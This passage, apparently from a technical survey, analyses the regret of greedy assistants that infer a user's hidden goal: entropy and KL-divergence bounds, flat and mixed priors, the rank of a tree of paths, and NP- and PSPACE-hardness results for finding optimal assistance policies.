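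The coarsened rule ignores the screen, since any name could have appeared under any goal. Each of the three rounds is therefore a tie. Suppose the layout always puts the displayed goal on the side that loses the assistant's tie-break. The assistant then mispredicts all three rounds in 99 per cent of episodes, and its expected regret is about 2.98. An assistant that took the screen into account would have an expected regret of about 0.02. (Ties aren't essential. With many goals and slightly uneven splits, the coarsened rule still loses almost the full entropy.)

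Fern and Tadepalli's limit of H on average regret is essentially the right one for the rule they analysed. For the greedy rule with the exact posterior, the right limit is H/2, because that rule weighs the evidence properly.

In exchange, the assistant gives up the cap on mispredictions in each episode. Take eight equally likely goals again, where the coarsened rule makes at most three mispredictions. Suppose an early clue makes the exact posterior so uneven that each goal is more likely than all the less likely ones combined. In every later round, the most likely remaining goal requires one action and all the others require another. The exact assistant always offers the action for the most likely goal, so an agent that wants the least likely one has to reject seven offers in a row. The coarsened rule would choose the action that the larger group of goals requires and make at most one misprediction.

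Given that clue, the least likely goal has a probability below 1 in 128, so the seven rejections add little to the average, though a user with that goal still has to make all seven. In general, the exact assistant can make up to |G| − 1 mispredictions, because a rejection may eliminate only one goal. With 1,024 equally likely goals, that means up to 1,023 mispredictions, compared with at most 10 for the coarsened rule.

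The exact posterior also requires more knowledge than the coarsened rule. To use the coarsened rule, the assistant only has to know which actions the agent finds acceptable and which moves the world can make. The exact posterior requires the probability of each action and move as well. These probabilities are harder to estimate for a new user, and the H/2 limit assumes that the assistant has them right.

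### When no other assistant can do better

Fern and Tadepalli also proved that in one class of problems, no assistant that doesn't know the goal can do better than the greedy one. In these problems, the agent has exactly one acceptable action in each state for any given goal, as with a user who always takes the same route to a given folder.

Such an agent acts the same way whatever the assistant offers, and the assistant always sees the action. The offer therefore affects only the current round's bonus, not the next state or what the assistant learns, so the assistant should make the offer most likely to earn that bonus.

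Fern and Tadepalli's proof uses the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a choice into its immediate reward and the value of everything that follows. The value of what follows is the same for every offer, so the best offer is the one with the highest immediate expected reward, which is what the greedy rule picks.

The theorem needs the world's moves not to favour some remaining goals over others, a condition the paper doesn't state explicitly. Without it, the proof is wrong to weight the remaining goals by their prior probabilities. In the example with the screen, every goal leaves one acceptable action in each state, yet the coarsened rule loses almost three bonuses that the exact rule would have earned. The proof works without this condition if the assistant uses the exact posterior.

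If the world behaves the same way under every goal and the agent always has only one acceptable action, the coarsened and exact posteriors are identical, because an agent with no choices has no habits to take into account. The cap then holds in each episode, the greedy assistant's average regret is at most H/2, and no other assistant can achieve a better average. Its worst case can still be poor, as it is for the shallow folder assistant.

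Fern and colleagues write that they have no version of this theorem for unequal bonuses. The core of the argument still seems to work if the assistant offers the action with the highest expected bonus, which is the bonus times its chance of acceptance. The offer still can't affect later rounds, so maximizing the immediate expected bonus is still optimal, though offering the action most likely to be accepted no longer is.

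### When the likeliest offer is a mistake

When several actions are acceptable, the assistant's offer can influence which one the agent takes, and the greedy rule ignores where that action leads. For example, a doorman problem might have eight equally likely errands and two rounds. The north door suits all eight errands and leads to a hall with eight exits, a different one for each errand. The east door suits seven of the errands and leads to a corridor with a single exit, which suits all seven.

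The greedy assistant opens the north door, because the agent is certain to use it. The agent walks into the hall, and the assistant learns nothing about the errand. It must then choose among eight equally likely exits, so its expected regret is 7/8.

A better assistant opens the east door first. With probability 7/8 the agent goes through it, and the assistant can then open the corridor's only exit without risk of a mistake. With probability 1/8 the agent goes north instead. The assistant has then made one misprediction, but the agent would refuse the east door on only one errand, so the assistant now knows which exit to open in the hall. The expected regret is 1/8, a seventh of the greedy assistant's.

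The ratio of the greedy assistant's regret to the lowest possible regret can be as large as we like. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely errands. The north door leads to a regular tree of forks with an errand at each end. The east door leads to a corridor without forks and suits all but one of the errands. The greedy assistant goes north and makes five mispredictions on average, which is exactly H/2. The better assistant goes east and has an expected regret of 1/1,024.

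A small regret against the omniscient assistant therefore doesn't mean that the greedy assistant is nearly as good as the best assistant that doesn't know the goal. But the H/2 limit caps the difference between the two, since no assistant can have negative regret. If the prior has two bits of entropy, planning ahead can avoid at most one more misprediction per episode, on average, than the greedy rule with the exact posterior. With ten bits, it might avoid five more.

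An assistant that looked two rounds ahead would avoid the hall with eight exits. But such a trap can lie any number of rounds away, and finding the best policy is computationally hard in general.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding benchmark than omniscience. In its setting, a person and an assistant share rewards over T rounds. The person's preferences may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only what the person does. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, one for each of them. Even in that pair, the assistant responds only to the person's actions, so those actions have to be useful in themselves and also signal the person's preferences.

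Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient learning methods whose shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, or as the square root of T if the assistant and agent share a code beforehand. They measure the shortfall against 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the benchmark's reward. They also proved that no efficient method can achieve a comparable guarantee for a larger fraction, unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The greedy assistant's H/2 limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it requires that the goal stay fixed and that the assistant already know how the agent behaves.

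## Keeping regret low for every goal: flat, mistaken and mixed priors

An assistant can serve an unlikely goal very badly and still have low average regret, so the limits on average regret guarantee little for rare goals.

### A chain of eight folders

Suppose a user starts in the outermost of eight nested folders and wants to save a file in one of them. In each of the first seven folders, the user saves the file there with probability 0.9 and otherwise opens the next folder down. The eighth has no subfolder, so a user who gets that far saves there. In each folder the assistant highlights either the Save button or the subfolder, and it mispredicts if the user does the other thing.

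The first folder is the destination with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.09 and the third with probability 0.009. The eighth is the destination once in ten million episodes.

A greedy assistant that knows these probabilities highlights Save every time, and each time the user goes deeper it has made a misprediction. Its expected regret is the chance that the user leaves the first folder, plus the chance that they leave the second, and so on:

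0.1 + 0.01 + … + 0.0000001 ≈ 0.11.

Each goal leaves the user only one acceptable action in each folder, so no assistant that doesn't know the goal can do better on average. But a user who wants the eighth folder has to reject seven wrong offers, the most possible. The cap on mispredictions doesn't reduce this number, because for a goal this unlikely the cap is log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.

The figure of one episode in ten million holds only if the 0.9 is correct. In practice, the 0.9 would be an estimate, perhaps from last month's files. If this month's project is in the eighth folder, the user would reject seven offers every time they saved their work.

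Now suppose the assistant treats all eight folders as equally likely. In the first folder, seven of the eight goals lie further down, so it highlights the subfolder. It keeps doing this until the seventh folder, where the two remaining goals are equally likely and we can have it highlight Save. If the user wants one of the first six folders, the assistant mispredicts once, when they reach that folder and stop. It also mispredicts once if they want the eighth folder, but never if they want the seventh.

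This assistant mispredicts at most once per episode. But it does so in nearly all of them, so its expected regret is almost exactly 1, nine times as high as before.

Any assistant with a worst case of 1 has this problem. If it highlighted Save in the first folder and the user went deeper, it would have used its one allowed misprediction while seven destinations were still possible, and it couldn't be sure of getting the rest right. So it has to highlight the subfolder first, which is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

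### What a mistaken prior costs

The flat assistant is one example of an assistant with a wrong prior. An assistant that assumes the prior J when the true prior is I follows the greedy rule with J in place of I. Fern and Tadepalli showed that their entropy theorem still holds in this case, with one extra term.

The halving argument never used the fact that the prior was true. It only needed the assistant to offer the action with the most mass behind it, so it works just as well when J supplies the masses. The cap on the number of mispredictions n for goal g becomes

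n ≤ log₂(1/J(g)).

The true prior matters only when we average over episodes, because it determines how often each goal comes up:

expected regret ≤ Σ I(g) · log₂(1/J(g)).

We can split each logarithm into log₂(1/I(g)) + log₂(I(g)/J(g)). The first part averages to the entropy H(I). The second averages to

D(I‖J) = Σ I(g) · log₂(I(g)/J(g)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true prior from the assumed one. The theorem is then

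expected regret ≤ H(I) + D(I‖J).

The divergence is zero when the two priors agree and positive otherwise. In terms of the codes discussed earlier, it is the average number of extra digits a user needs to name goals drawn from I when the code is designed for J.

For the chain, H(I) is about 0.52 bits. The flat prior gives every folder log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the limit on regret is 3 and the divergence is 3 − 0.52 = 2.48 bits. The flat assistant's regret is about 1, well below the limit.

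The divergence depends on which of the two priors is true. Suppose the user chooses among the eight folders with equal probability, but the assistant's prior is the 0.9 chain. The entropy is 3 bits and the divergence is about 8.76, so the limit is about 11.76. The actual average is 3.5, because the assistant can be wrong at most seven times. Giving a common goal too little probability raises the limit a lot. Giving a goal too much doesn't raise it directly, but the extra probability has to come from other goals.

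Small errors in the prior raise the limit only slightly. If J gives every goal at least half of its true probability, each logarithm in the divergence is at most 1, so the limit rises by at most one misprediction. If J gives some goal only a thousandth of its true probability, the cap for that goal rises by about ten mispredictions.

The theorem adds the divergence to the limit on regret, so it doesn't strictly bound the extra regret from using the wrong prior, although Fern and Tadepalli introduce it that way. Actual regret can rise by more than the divergence. Suppose an assistant faces one fork with two goals, of probability 0.51 and 0.49, and swaps the two probabilities. Its expected regret rises by 0.02, from 0.49 to 0.51, but the divergence is only about 0.001 bits. That regret is still far below the limit, which is just over 1.

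The theorem also covers only mistakes in the probabilities the assistant assigns to the goals. The assistant must still know which actions each goal makes acceptable. Fern and Tadepalli left similar results for other approximations as an open problem.

### A cap that needs no knowledge of the user

With a flat prior over N goals, J(g) is 1/N for every goal, so the cap on mispredictions becomes

n ≤ log₂ N

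in every episode. The true prior doesn't appear in this limit at all. A newly installed assistant that knows nothing about its user's habits can rely on it, and so can one whose user changes habits from one day to the next, as long as the goal stays fixed within each episode.

Fern and Tadepalli first derive a weaker, average-case version from the theorem about mistaken priors. The divergence of any prior I from the flat one is log₂ N − H(I), so adding the entropy H(I) gives log₂ N. They then note that the proof caps each episode separately, so the result also holds in the worst case.

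The cap grows slowly with the number of goals. Rounded down to whole mispredictions, it is 3 for 8 goals, 9 for 1,000 and 19 for 1,000,000. Computation grows much faster. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024), which applies the halving algorithm to a problem about dividing graphs, points out that a straightforward implementation has to go through all the remaining hypotheses in each round. With a million possible goals, the assistant would have to check a million entries before its first offer, unless the goals have structure it can exploit.

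When N is a power of two, this is the lowest possible cap that depends only on N, because in the regular folder tree every assistant's regret reaches the cap for at least one destination. On a particular problem, the smallest possible worst-case regret may be lower. In the chain, for example, it is 1, while the cap is 3. When both the agent and the world are predictable, a quantity called tree rank measures this smallest worst-case regret.

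The flat assistant keeps its cap but ignores what it might know about the user. In the regular tree with 1,024 destinations, every fork is a tie under the flat prior. If a user wants the same folder 99 per cent of the time and the assistant happens to break each tie the wrong way for that folder, it makes the same ten mispredictions in almost every episode. It could break ties using its best guess about the user without weakening its cap. But a slightly lopsided tree has no ties, and the flat rule follows the branch with more folders.

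### Goals that the assistant has left out

The caps give no finite bound for a goal with J(g) = 0. That goal's cap, log₂(1/J(g)), is infinite, and the divergence is also infinite if the user ever has that goal.

In this case the true goal is never on the assistant's list. Rejections still halve the remaining mass, but now it can also drop to zero. The user may eventually do something that none of the listed goals allows, which leaves the list empty and gives every action a total of zero. The assistant then has nothing to base its next offer on and may be wrong in every remaining round. Until then it may have looked quite successful, because the user's path can agree with a listed goal for a long time.

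This can easily happen with file folders. Fern and colleagues point out that FolderPredictor considered only folders the user had visited before and the folders above them, so it could not predict a newly created folder. Robots that share control with a person have a similar limitation. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) observes that earlier systems of this kind often restrict the person's goals to places or to behaviours the robot has already seen, whereas a person in a kitchen may want the oven opened. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) makes the related complaint that formal models of assistance can't represent the open-ended preferences people bring to a language model.

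A flat prior doesn't solve this, since it is flat only over the goals on the list. If the list has no natural end, there isn't even a flat prior to use, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. But the probabilities can shrink slowly instead. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) has a learner with an endless list of experts, and gives the expert in position i a starting weight of

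1/(i(i + 1)).

These weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. The learner there uses a different voting rule, but a greedy assistant could take the same weights as its prior J. The goal in position i would then have a cap of log₂(i(i + 1)), which is 1 for the first goal, less than 7 for the tenth and about 20 for the thousandth. A flat prior over a thousand goals has a cap of about 10. So if an assistant doesn't know where the list ends, its cap is roughly double the flat prior's for goals far down the list, and lower for those near the top. It still needs to name each goal and work out what the user would do to reach it.

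A learner can also switch methods once it has ruled out every function on its list. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) describes a learner that starts with the halving algorithm and, when no functions are left, brings them all back for a weighted vote in which functions with fewer past mistakes count for more. This is a sensible fallback, but a function with few mistakes so far may still be a poor guide to a goal that was never on the list.

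### Mixing the believed prior with a flat one

An assistant that has some idea of the user's habits doesn't have to choose between trusting it and ignoring it. It can average the two priors:

J(g) = (1/2) · I(g) + (1/2) · (1/N).

Here I is the prior the assistant believes in, which we can take to be the true one for now. Fern and Tadepalli don't analyse this mixture, but a limit for it follows directly from their theorem about mistaken priors. J(g) is at least half of I(g), so the cap for g is at most 1 + log₂(1/I(g)). J(g) is also at least half of 1/N, so the cap is at most 1 + log₂ N. Both hold at once, and therefore

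regret ≤ 1 + min(log₂(1/I(g)), log₂ N) for each goal g.

For any goal, the mixture's cap is at most one misprediction higher than the lower of the two priors' caps. Its average regret is at most H(I) + 1. If the assistant's beliefs are wrong, or give the goal zero probability, the regret is still at most 1 + log₂ N for every goal on the list.

The extra 1 can be read as one extra digit in a code. Suppose the user could name a folder using either of two codebooks, one that gives favourites short names and one that gives all folders names of the same length. They would need one more digit at the start to say which codebook they were using.

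In the chain, the mixture gives the first folder a probability of 0.5125, more than the other seven combined, so the assistant highlights Save. If the user goes deeper, the second folder has a probability of 0.1075, against 0.38 for the six below it. The assistant then highlights the subfolder at each step until the seventh folder, where it highlights Save by a narrow margin. So it makes no mispredictions when the goal is the first folder, one when it is the seventh, and two when it is any other. Its average is about 0.1 · 2 = 0.20.

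The table compares the three assistants, whose expected regret is at most H(I) + D(I‖J). The last column shows what would happen if the user chose among all eight folders with equal probability while each assistant kept its prior.

| Prior the greedy assistant uses | Expected regret | Limit on expected regret | Worst-case regret | Expected regret if all folders were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
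| True prior of the chain | 0.11 | 0.52 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Flat prior | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.20 | 1.20 | 2 | 1.625 |

In this example the mixture looks like the best choice for most purposes. It makes 0.09 more mispredictions per episode on average but cuts the worst case from seven to two. No assistant with a worst case of two could have a lower average here. Such an assistant must get the first folder right, or its average would be at least 0.9. Once the user has gone deeper, it can make only one more misprediction, so it faces the same constraint as the flat assistant did at the start.

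The two priors don't have to be weighted equally. If the believed prior has weight w, the mixture's cap exceeds the believed prior's by at most log₂(1/w), and the flat prior's by at most log₂(1/(1 − w)). With w = 0.9, these are about 0.15 and 3.3. In the chain, that assistant highlights Save in the first two folders before switching, which gives an average regret of 0.12 and a worst case of 3. With w = 0.99, the average is 0.112 and the worst case is 4. Raising w further can barely lower the average, since the best possible is 0.111.

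Choosing w means deciding how far to trust the believed prior. Fern and colleagues used a mixture like this in a folder predictor and estimated its weight from how often the user returned to old folders.

### Switching after too many rejections

The same conflict arises when someone chooses tests to identify an unknown object, as a doctor does when diagnosing an illness. *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation* (Cicalese, Laber and Saettler, 2013) gives an example with n objects of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, where a test can split the objects in any way. The procedure that uses the fewest tests on average needs at most 3 on average but n − 1 in the worst case. The procedure with the best worst case always needs log₂ n. With 1,024 objects, a patient could need up to 1,023 tests under the first procedure, while every patient needs 10 under the second. Cicalese and colleagues mention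 cases of poisoning, where a long series of tests could be fatal, and also worry that the probabilities may be inaccurate estimates.

In their problem every test costs something, whatever its result, while an accepted offer costs the assistant nothing. But a remedy from that field carries over. *Trading off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems* (Saettler, Laber and Cicalese, 2014) combines a procedure that has a low expected cost E with another that has a low worst-case cost W. The combined procedure follows the first until its cost reaches about ρ · W, for any positive ρ, and then switches to the second for the objects that are still possible. Its worst-case cost is at most (1 + ρ) · W and its expected cost at most (1 + 1/ρ) · E. When all tests cost the same, choosing the switching point more carefully improves these limits. For ρ = 2, the limit on the expected cost falls from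 1.5 · E to 1.25 · E.

An assistant can do the same by counting rejections. It starts with the prior it believes in, and after k rejections it switches to a flat prior over the consistent goals. It can then make at most log₂ N more mispredictions, for a total of at most k + log₂ N.

Its average can't suffer much either. The switch affects only episodes in which the original assistant would have had at least k rejections anyway. In those, the total is now at most k + log₂ N, so the average rises by a factor of at most

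1 + (log₂ N)/k.

With 1,024 goals and k = 10, the assistant makes at most 20 mispredictions in any episode, and on average at most twice as many as it would have made without the switch. This derivation applies Saettler and colleagues' reasoning to helper-action MDPs, which they don't discuss.

In the chain, switching after the first rejection leads to exactly the same offers as the half-and-half mixture, but the guarantees differ. The mixture can add one misprediction to the limit on the average, which matters little if the entropy is ten bits but a lot if the assistant is nearly always right. Switching multiplies the average instead, so an assistant that averages 0.01 mispredictions would average at most 0.02 when k = log₂ N. This guarantee is much stronger for a user with very regular habits, and the assistant only has to count its rejections to provide it.

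## The smallest possible worst-case regret, and what is hard to compute

The logarithmic cap on mispredictions can be well above the smallest possible worst-case regret, as in the chain of eight folders. Fern and Tadepalli found a way to calculate this smallest value exactly when the world is predictable and each goal allows the agent only one acceptable action in each state. They also proved that finding the best policy is computationally hard in more general problems.

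### The rank of a tree of paths

In a predictable world, an agent with one acceptable action per state follows a single path for each goal. If we draw the paths for all the goals together, they form a tree. Two paths coincide until they reach a state where the two goals require different actions, and there the tree forks. Each node stands for a state and the set of goals whose paths pass through it. (If the episode can begin in several states, each has its own tree, and the tree with the highest rank determines the worst case.)

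We calculate the rank of the tree from the leaves up:

- A leaf has rank 0.
- If one child of a node has a higher rank than all the others, the node has the same rank as that child.
- If two or more children tie for the highest rank, the node's rank is one higher than theirs.

The rank of the tree is the rank of its starting node.

In the chain of eight folders, a user in the seventh folder either saves there or moves on to the eighth. Both options lead to rank 0, so the seventh folder has rank 1. In the sixth folder, saving leads to rank 0 and moving on leads to rank 1, so the sixth folder also has rank 1. By the same reasoning, every earlier folder has rank 1, and the first folder would still have rank 1 in a chain of a thousand.

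In the regular folder tree with eight destinations, the two branches at every fork have equal rank. The lowest forks have rank 1, those above them have rank 2, and the starting folder has rank 3. Other layouts have ranks in between. For example, a folder that leads to two separate chains of four destinations has rank 2, because each chain has rank 1.

With N goals, the rank is at most log₂ N. Each increase in rank requires two branches that already have the lower rank, so a tree of rank r has at least 2ʳ leaves. But a tree with many leaves can still have rank 1, so log₂ N can be far above the actual rank.

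### Why the rank equals the smallest worst-case regret

Fern and Tadepalli proved that in these problems, the rank is exactly the worst-case regret of the best possible policy. Let V be the smallest worst-case regret from a given node onwards, and Vᵢ the same quantity for its child i. If the assistant offers the step to child i and the agent accepts, the remaining regret is at most Vᵢ. If the agent goes to another child j instead, the assistant has made one misprediction and may still lose Vⱼ. The assistant chooses i to make the worse of these outcomes as small as possible:

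V = minᵢ max(Vᵢ, 1 + Vⱼ for every j other than i).

At a leaf there is nothing left to predict, so V and the rank are both 0. For any other node, suppose V equals the rank at each of its children, and let r be the highest rank among them.

Suppose first that only one child has rank r, and the assistant offers the step to that child. If the agent accepts, the remaining regret is at most r. If the agent rejects the offer, it moves to a child of rank r − 1 or lower, so the total is again at most r. With any other offer, the agent might go to the child of rank r and bring the total to r + 1. The node's V is therefore r, which is also its rank.

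Now suppose that at least two children have rank r. Whichever step the assistant offers, the agent may go to a child of rank r that the assistant didn't choose, so the total can reach r + 1. It can't go higher, since every child has rank at most r. The node's V is therefore r + 1, which again equals its rank.

The proof also gives the best policy, which is to offer the step to the highest-ranked child and break ties in any way.

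An assistant that randomizes its offers can't lower this maximum, because an unlucky run may still contain as many mispredictions. It can lower the expected number for the worst-case goal to half the average depth of a path when a coin flip decides each fork. Filmus and colleagues found the same quantity in online learning. In the chain, randomizing only reduces the figure from 1 to about 0.99.

The proof assumes that the branches at a node begin with different actions. This can fail because the model allows the world to respond differently to the same action depending on the goal. If a single action leads to two branches, the agent accepts it for the goals on both, so a tie between them adds no regret and the rank is too high. To correct this, we can take the highest rank among the branches that share an action, then compare the actions instead of the branches.

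Calculating the rank takes little time. The tree has at most one path per goal, and no path visits a state twice, because an agent with fixed habits would then loop forever. In the doorman grid, with 49 squares and ten errands, the tree has at most 490 nodes. The assistant needs to visit each node only once to find its rank and the best offer there. Fern and Tadepalli therefore conclude that the best worst-case policy can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

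### The harder branch and the fuller branch

The best worst-case policy can differ from the greedy rule even when the prior is uniform. The greedy rule offers the branch with the most goals, while the rank-based policy offers the branch where the assistant might still make the most mistakes.

Suppose a home folder contains Archive, which leads to a chain of five destinations, and Projects, which leads to a regular tree of four. The greedy assistant highlights Archive because it has more destinations. If the user opens Projects, that is one misprediction, and the assistant may make two more in the regular tree, for a total of three. Projects has rank 2 and Archive has rank 1, so the other assistant highlights Projects. It makes at most two mispredictions in total, because at most two can follow if the user opens Projects, and at most one more can follow the first if the user opens Archive.

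Littlestone had used nine functions arranged in much the same way to show that the halving algorithm isn't always the best learner.

The difference can become much larger. Suppose we make the nine-destination tree one branch of a new fork and put a chain of ten destinations on the other side. Repeating this with chains of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 destinations gives a tree that has 639 destinations but still has rank 2. At each of these new forks, the greedy assistant highlights the chain because it has one more destination than the other branch. A user who keeps turning away from the chains may have to reject nine offers, the most that the logarithmic cap allows. An assistant that follows the ranks mispredicts at most twice.

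However, the ranks don't depend on how likely each goal is. For agents with one acceptable action per state, greedy help with the exact posterior has the lowest average regret, and the rank-based policy may do considerably worse on average.

### Rank in decision trees and online learning

The idea of rank came from research on decision trees, which classify an object by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler (1989), in *Learning Decision Trees from Random Examples*, defined rank for trees with two branches at each question and used it to measure how hard it is to learn an unknown tree from examples. For any fixed rank, they found a learning method whose running time is polynomial in the number of variables the questions can use. Fern and Tadepalli extended the definition to trees with any number of branches at each question.

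Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, informally describes a decision tree's rank as the depth of the largest complete binary tree it contains. With m examples, n variables and rank r, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's method takes time at most proportional to m · (n + 1)²ʳ. Trees of rank 1, such as the folder chain, are "decision lists", which check one condition after another and give an answer as soon as one applies.

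*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that a yes-or-no tree of rank r can be converted into a tree of depth r that computes the same function, if the new tree can use a more powerful kind of question. The regret of an assistant that follows the ranks likewise depends on the tree's rank, however long its paths are.

Online learning has a closely related measure. In Littlestone's framework, the adversary can plan its examples as a complete binary tree in which every path agrees with at least one function on the learner's list. The adversary shows the learner the example at the top, declares the prediction wrong, moves down the branch for the other answer, and repeats. A tree of depth k therefore forces k mistakes. Littlestone proved that the best learner never makes more mistakes than the depth of the deepest such tree. Researchers now call this depth the Littlestone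 dimension.

His best learner computes the depth of the tree that each answer would leave the adversary, then predicts the answer that leaves the deeper tree. This is the same choice as offering the step to the highest-ranked child.

The two measures can differ because the adversary may choose any examples, while in an assistance problem the layout of the world determines which states follow each action. Suppose a learner must predict the answers to questions of the form "Is it greater than x?" about an unknown number from 1 to 8. If the questions go through x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner can predict "yes" until the first "no", which reveals the number, so it makes at most one mistake. If the order is 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7, it may make three mistakes, first on 4, then on 2 or 6, and then on one of the odd numbers. The Littlestone dimension is 3 because it assumes the worst order. In an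 assistance problem, the first order corresponds to eight folders arranged in a chain, and the second to the same folders arranged in a regular tree.

*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) studies learners that know the whole sequence of examples in advance, but not the labels. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour showed in 1997 that the best mistake bound such a learner can guarantee is the highest rank among the trees for all possible sequences. This bound is never more than the Littlestone dimension d. Hanneke and colleagues proved that it is at least of order log d if the sequences can be long enough, so knowing the examples in advance can't remove the difficulty altogether.

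### Two acceptable actions make the worst case hard to minimize

If a goal leaves the agent two or more acceptable actions, the assistant's offers can affect which path the agent takes, so the goal no longer determines a single path. Fern and Tadepalli proved that minimizing worst-case regret is then NP-complete, even in a predictable world where the number of acceptable actions has a fixed limit of two or more.

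NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method exists for such problems. Here the yes-or-no question is whether some policy has worst-case regret of at most r.

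The evidence for a "yes" is the policy itself, written out as a tree of offers and responses. We have to show that this tree doesn't become too large to check. For any one goal, an accepted offer has only one possible result, but after a rejection the agent may take any of up to k acceptable actions. If every round could end in a rejection, the number of paths might double each time, even with k = 2. But the flat greedy policy guarantees at most log₂ N rejections, so the best policy needs no more than that either. Each goal therefore has at most k raised to the power log₂ N paths, and all N goals together have at most

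N · k^(log₂ N) = N^(1 + log₂ k)

paths. For k = 2 this is N². The logarithmic cap on the greedy assistant's regret is thus what makes the best policy small enough to check.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Fern and Tadepalli translated 3-SAT into an assistance problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", is true. In the translation, each clause is a possible goal, and the assistant offers a value for one variable after another. The agent accepts every offer unless the value offered for the last variable in its clause would make the clause false. It then chooses the opposite value.

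For example, suppose the agent's clause is the one above. The assistant offers false for x₁ and true for x₂, and the agent accepts both, although neither helps. If the assistant now offers false for x₃, the agent rejects it and sets x₃ to true.

If some assignment makes every clause true, the assistant can offer that assignment and will never be rejected. If there is no such assignment, any series of offers will make at least one clause false, and an agent with that clause as its goal will reject one offer. The smallest worst-case regret is therefore 0 if such an assignment exists and 1 if it doesn't.

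Expected regret is also hard to minimize. If all clauses are equally likely to be the goal, expected regret is the share of clauses that the assistant's offers would leave false, so minimizing it means satisfying as many clauses as possible. Fern and Tadepalli showed that minimizing expected regret is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but left open whether it is in NP.

In this construction, the assistant can see from the state which variable comes next and whether the hidden clause is already true, but this doesn't help it. Once the clause is true, the agent will accept anything. Until then, the assistant learns only that the hidden clause isn't one of those it has already made true, and it has nothing left to do for those.

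In the theorem's proof, the same action changes the state in different ways depending on the hidden goal. In the doorman grid, which Fern and colleagues mention as an example with two acceptable actions, walking east leads to the same square whatever the agent's errand. The proof therefore doesn't show that doorman problems are hard.

### A formula as a hidden goal

Suppose we want to know whether any assistant policy in a general hidden-goal MDP reaches a given expected reward within a given number of rounds. Fern and Tadepalli proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the world is predictable. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that it also contains harder ones. If so, this problem is not in NP.

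For partially observable MDPs, the same question is NP-complete if the world is predictable. In a hidden-goal MDP, however, the agent may still act at random, and its random actions can have the same effect as an unpredictable world.

The proof starts from a puzzle in which some variables are beyond the player's control. Consider the formula

for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂).

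The formula is true because we can choose x₂ after seeing x₁ and give it the opposite value. Longer formulas alternate in the same way between variables that can take any value and variables that we choose. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Fern and Tadepalli turn the formula into an assistance problem as follows:

1. The agent secretly picks one of the clauses as its goal, each with equal probability.
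2. The agent sets the "for every" variables by flipping a coin, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables, in the order in which they appear in the formula.
3. When all the variables have values, the assistant receives a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 otherwise.

The agent's coin flips don't depend on its goal, so they reveal nothing about it. As in the 3-SAT construction, the assistant may see that the clause has become true, but by then it has nothing left to do. It learns that a clause is false only when the episode is over. To be certain of the reward, it must make every clause true for every sequence of coin flips, and it can do this if and only if the formula is true.

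In the small example, the assistant waits until the coin sets x₁, chooses the opposite value for x₂ and always earns the reward. If it had to choose x₂ first, it couldn't satisfy both clauses for both values of x₁. If it chose true, for example, it would fail when the coin made x₁ true and the hidden clause was the second one. That happens a quarter of the time, so its expected reward would be 3/4.

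The difference may be far smaller in longer formulas. With 100 clauses and 40 coin flips, a false formula may fail for just one clause and one series of flips, which leaves the expected reward about one hundred-trillionth below 1. The proof shows that telling this value from exactly 1 is hard, but it doesn't show that finding a policy that comes close is hard.

Fern and Tadepalli call the problems in this proof "quite pathological", and helper-action MDPs exclude the agents in those problems. But exact reward maximization is still PSPACE-complete in helper-action MDPs if the world is random. The proof is the same except that the world now flips the coins, and the agent accepts every value the assistant offers until the last one, which it accepts only if its clause comes out true. The assistant can be certain of every bonus exactly when the formula is true.

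The table shows how the difficulty depends on the agent and the world.

| Problem | Acceptable actions per state and goal | World | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in a hidden-goal MDP | no restriction | predictable | PSPACE-complete |
| Expected reward in a helper-action MDP | no restriction | random | PSPACE-complete |
| Worst-case regret in a helper-action MDP | at most k, for a fixed k ≥ 2 | predictable | NP-complete |
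| Expected regret in a helper-action MDP | at most k, for a fixed k ≥ 2 | predictable | at least as hard as NP |
| Worst-case regret in a helper-action MDP | one | predictable | polynomial time |

### Why greedy help can still have a guarantee

These results are consistent with the greedy assistant's guarantees, which hold in every helper-action MDP. The hard problems above leave very little regret to avoid. In the helper-action version of the formula puzzle, the agent accepts every offer before the last, so any assistant makes at most one misprediction. It is hard to tell whether the best policy's expected regret is exactly 0 or slightly more, and the greedy guarantees don't determine which, because they only limit how far the assistant can fall behind the omniscient one.

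Joining ten puzzles end to end makes up to ten mispredictions depend on solving them, but this also raises the logarithmic cap. The agent's goal must now specify one clause from each puzzle, so with m clauses per puzzle there are m¹⁰ possible goals and the cap becomes 10 · log₂ m. This is at least ten when m is at least two, so the greedy assistant stays within its cap even if it fails every puzzle.

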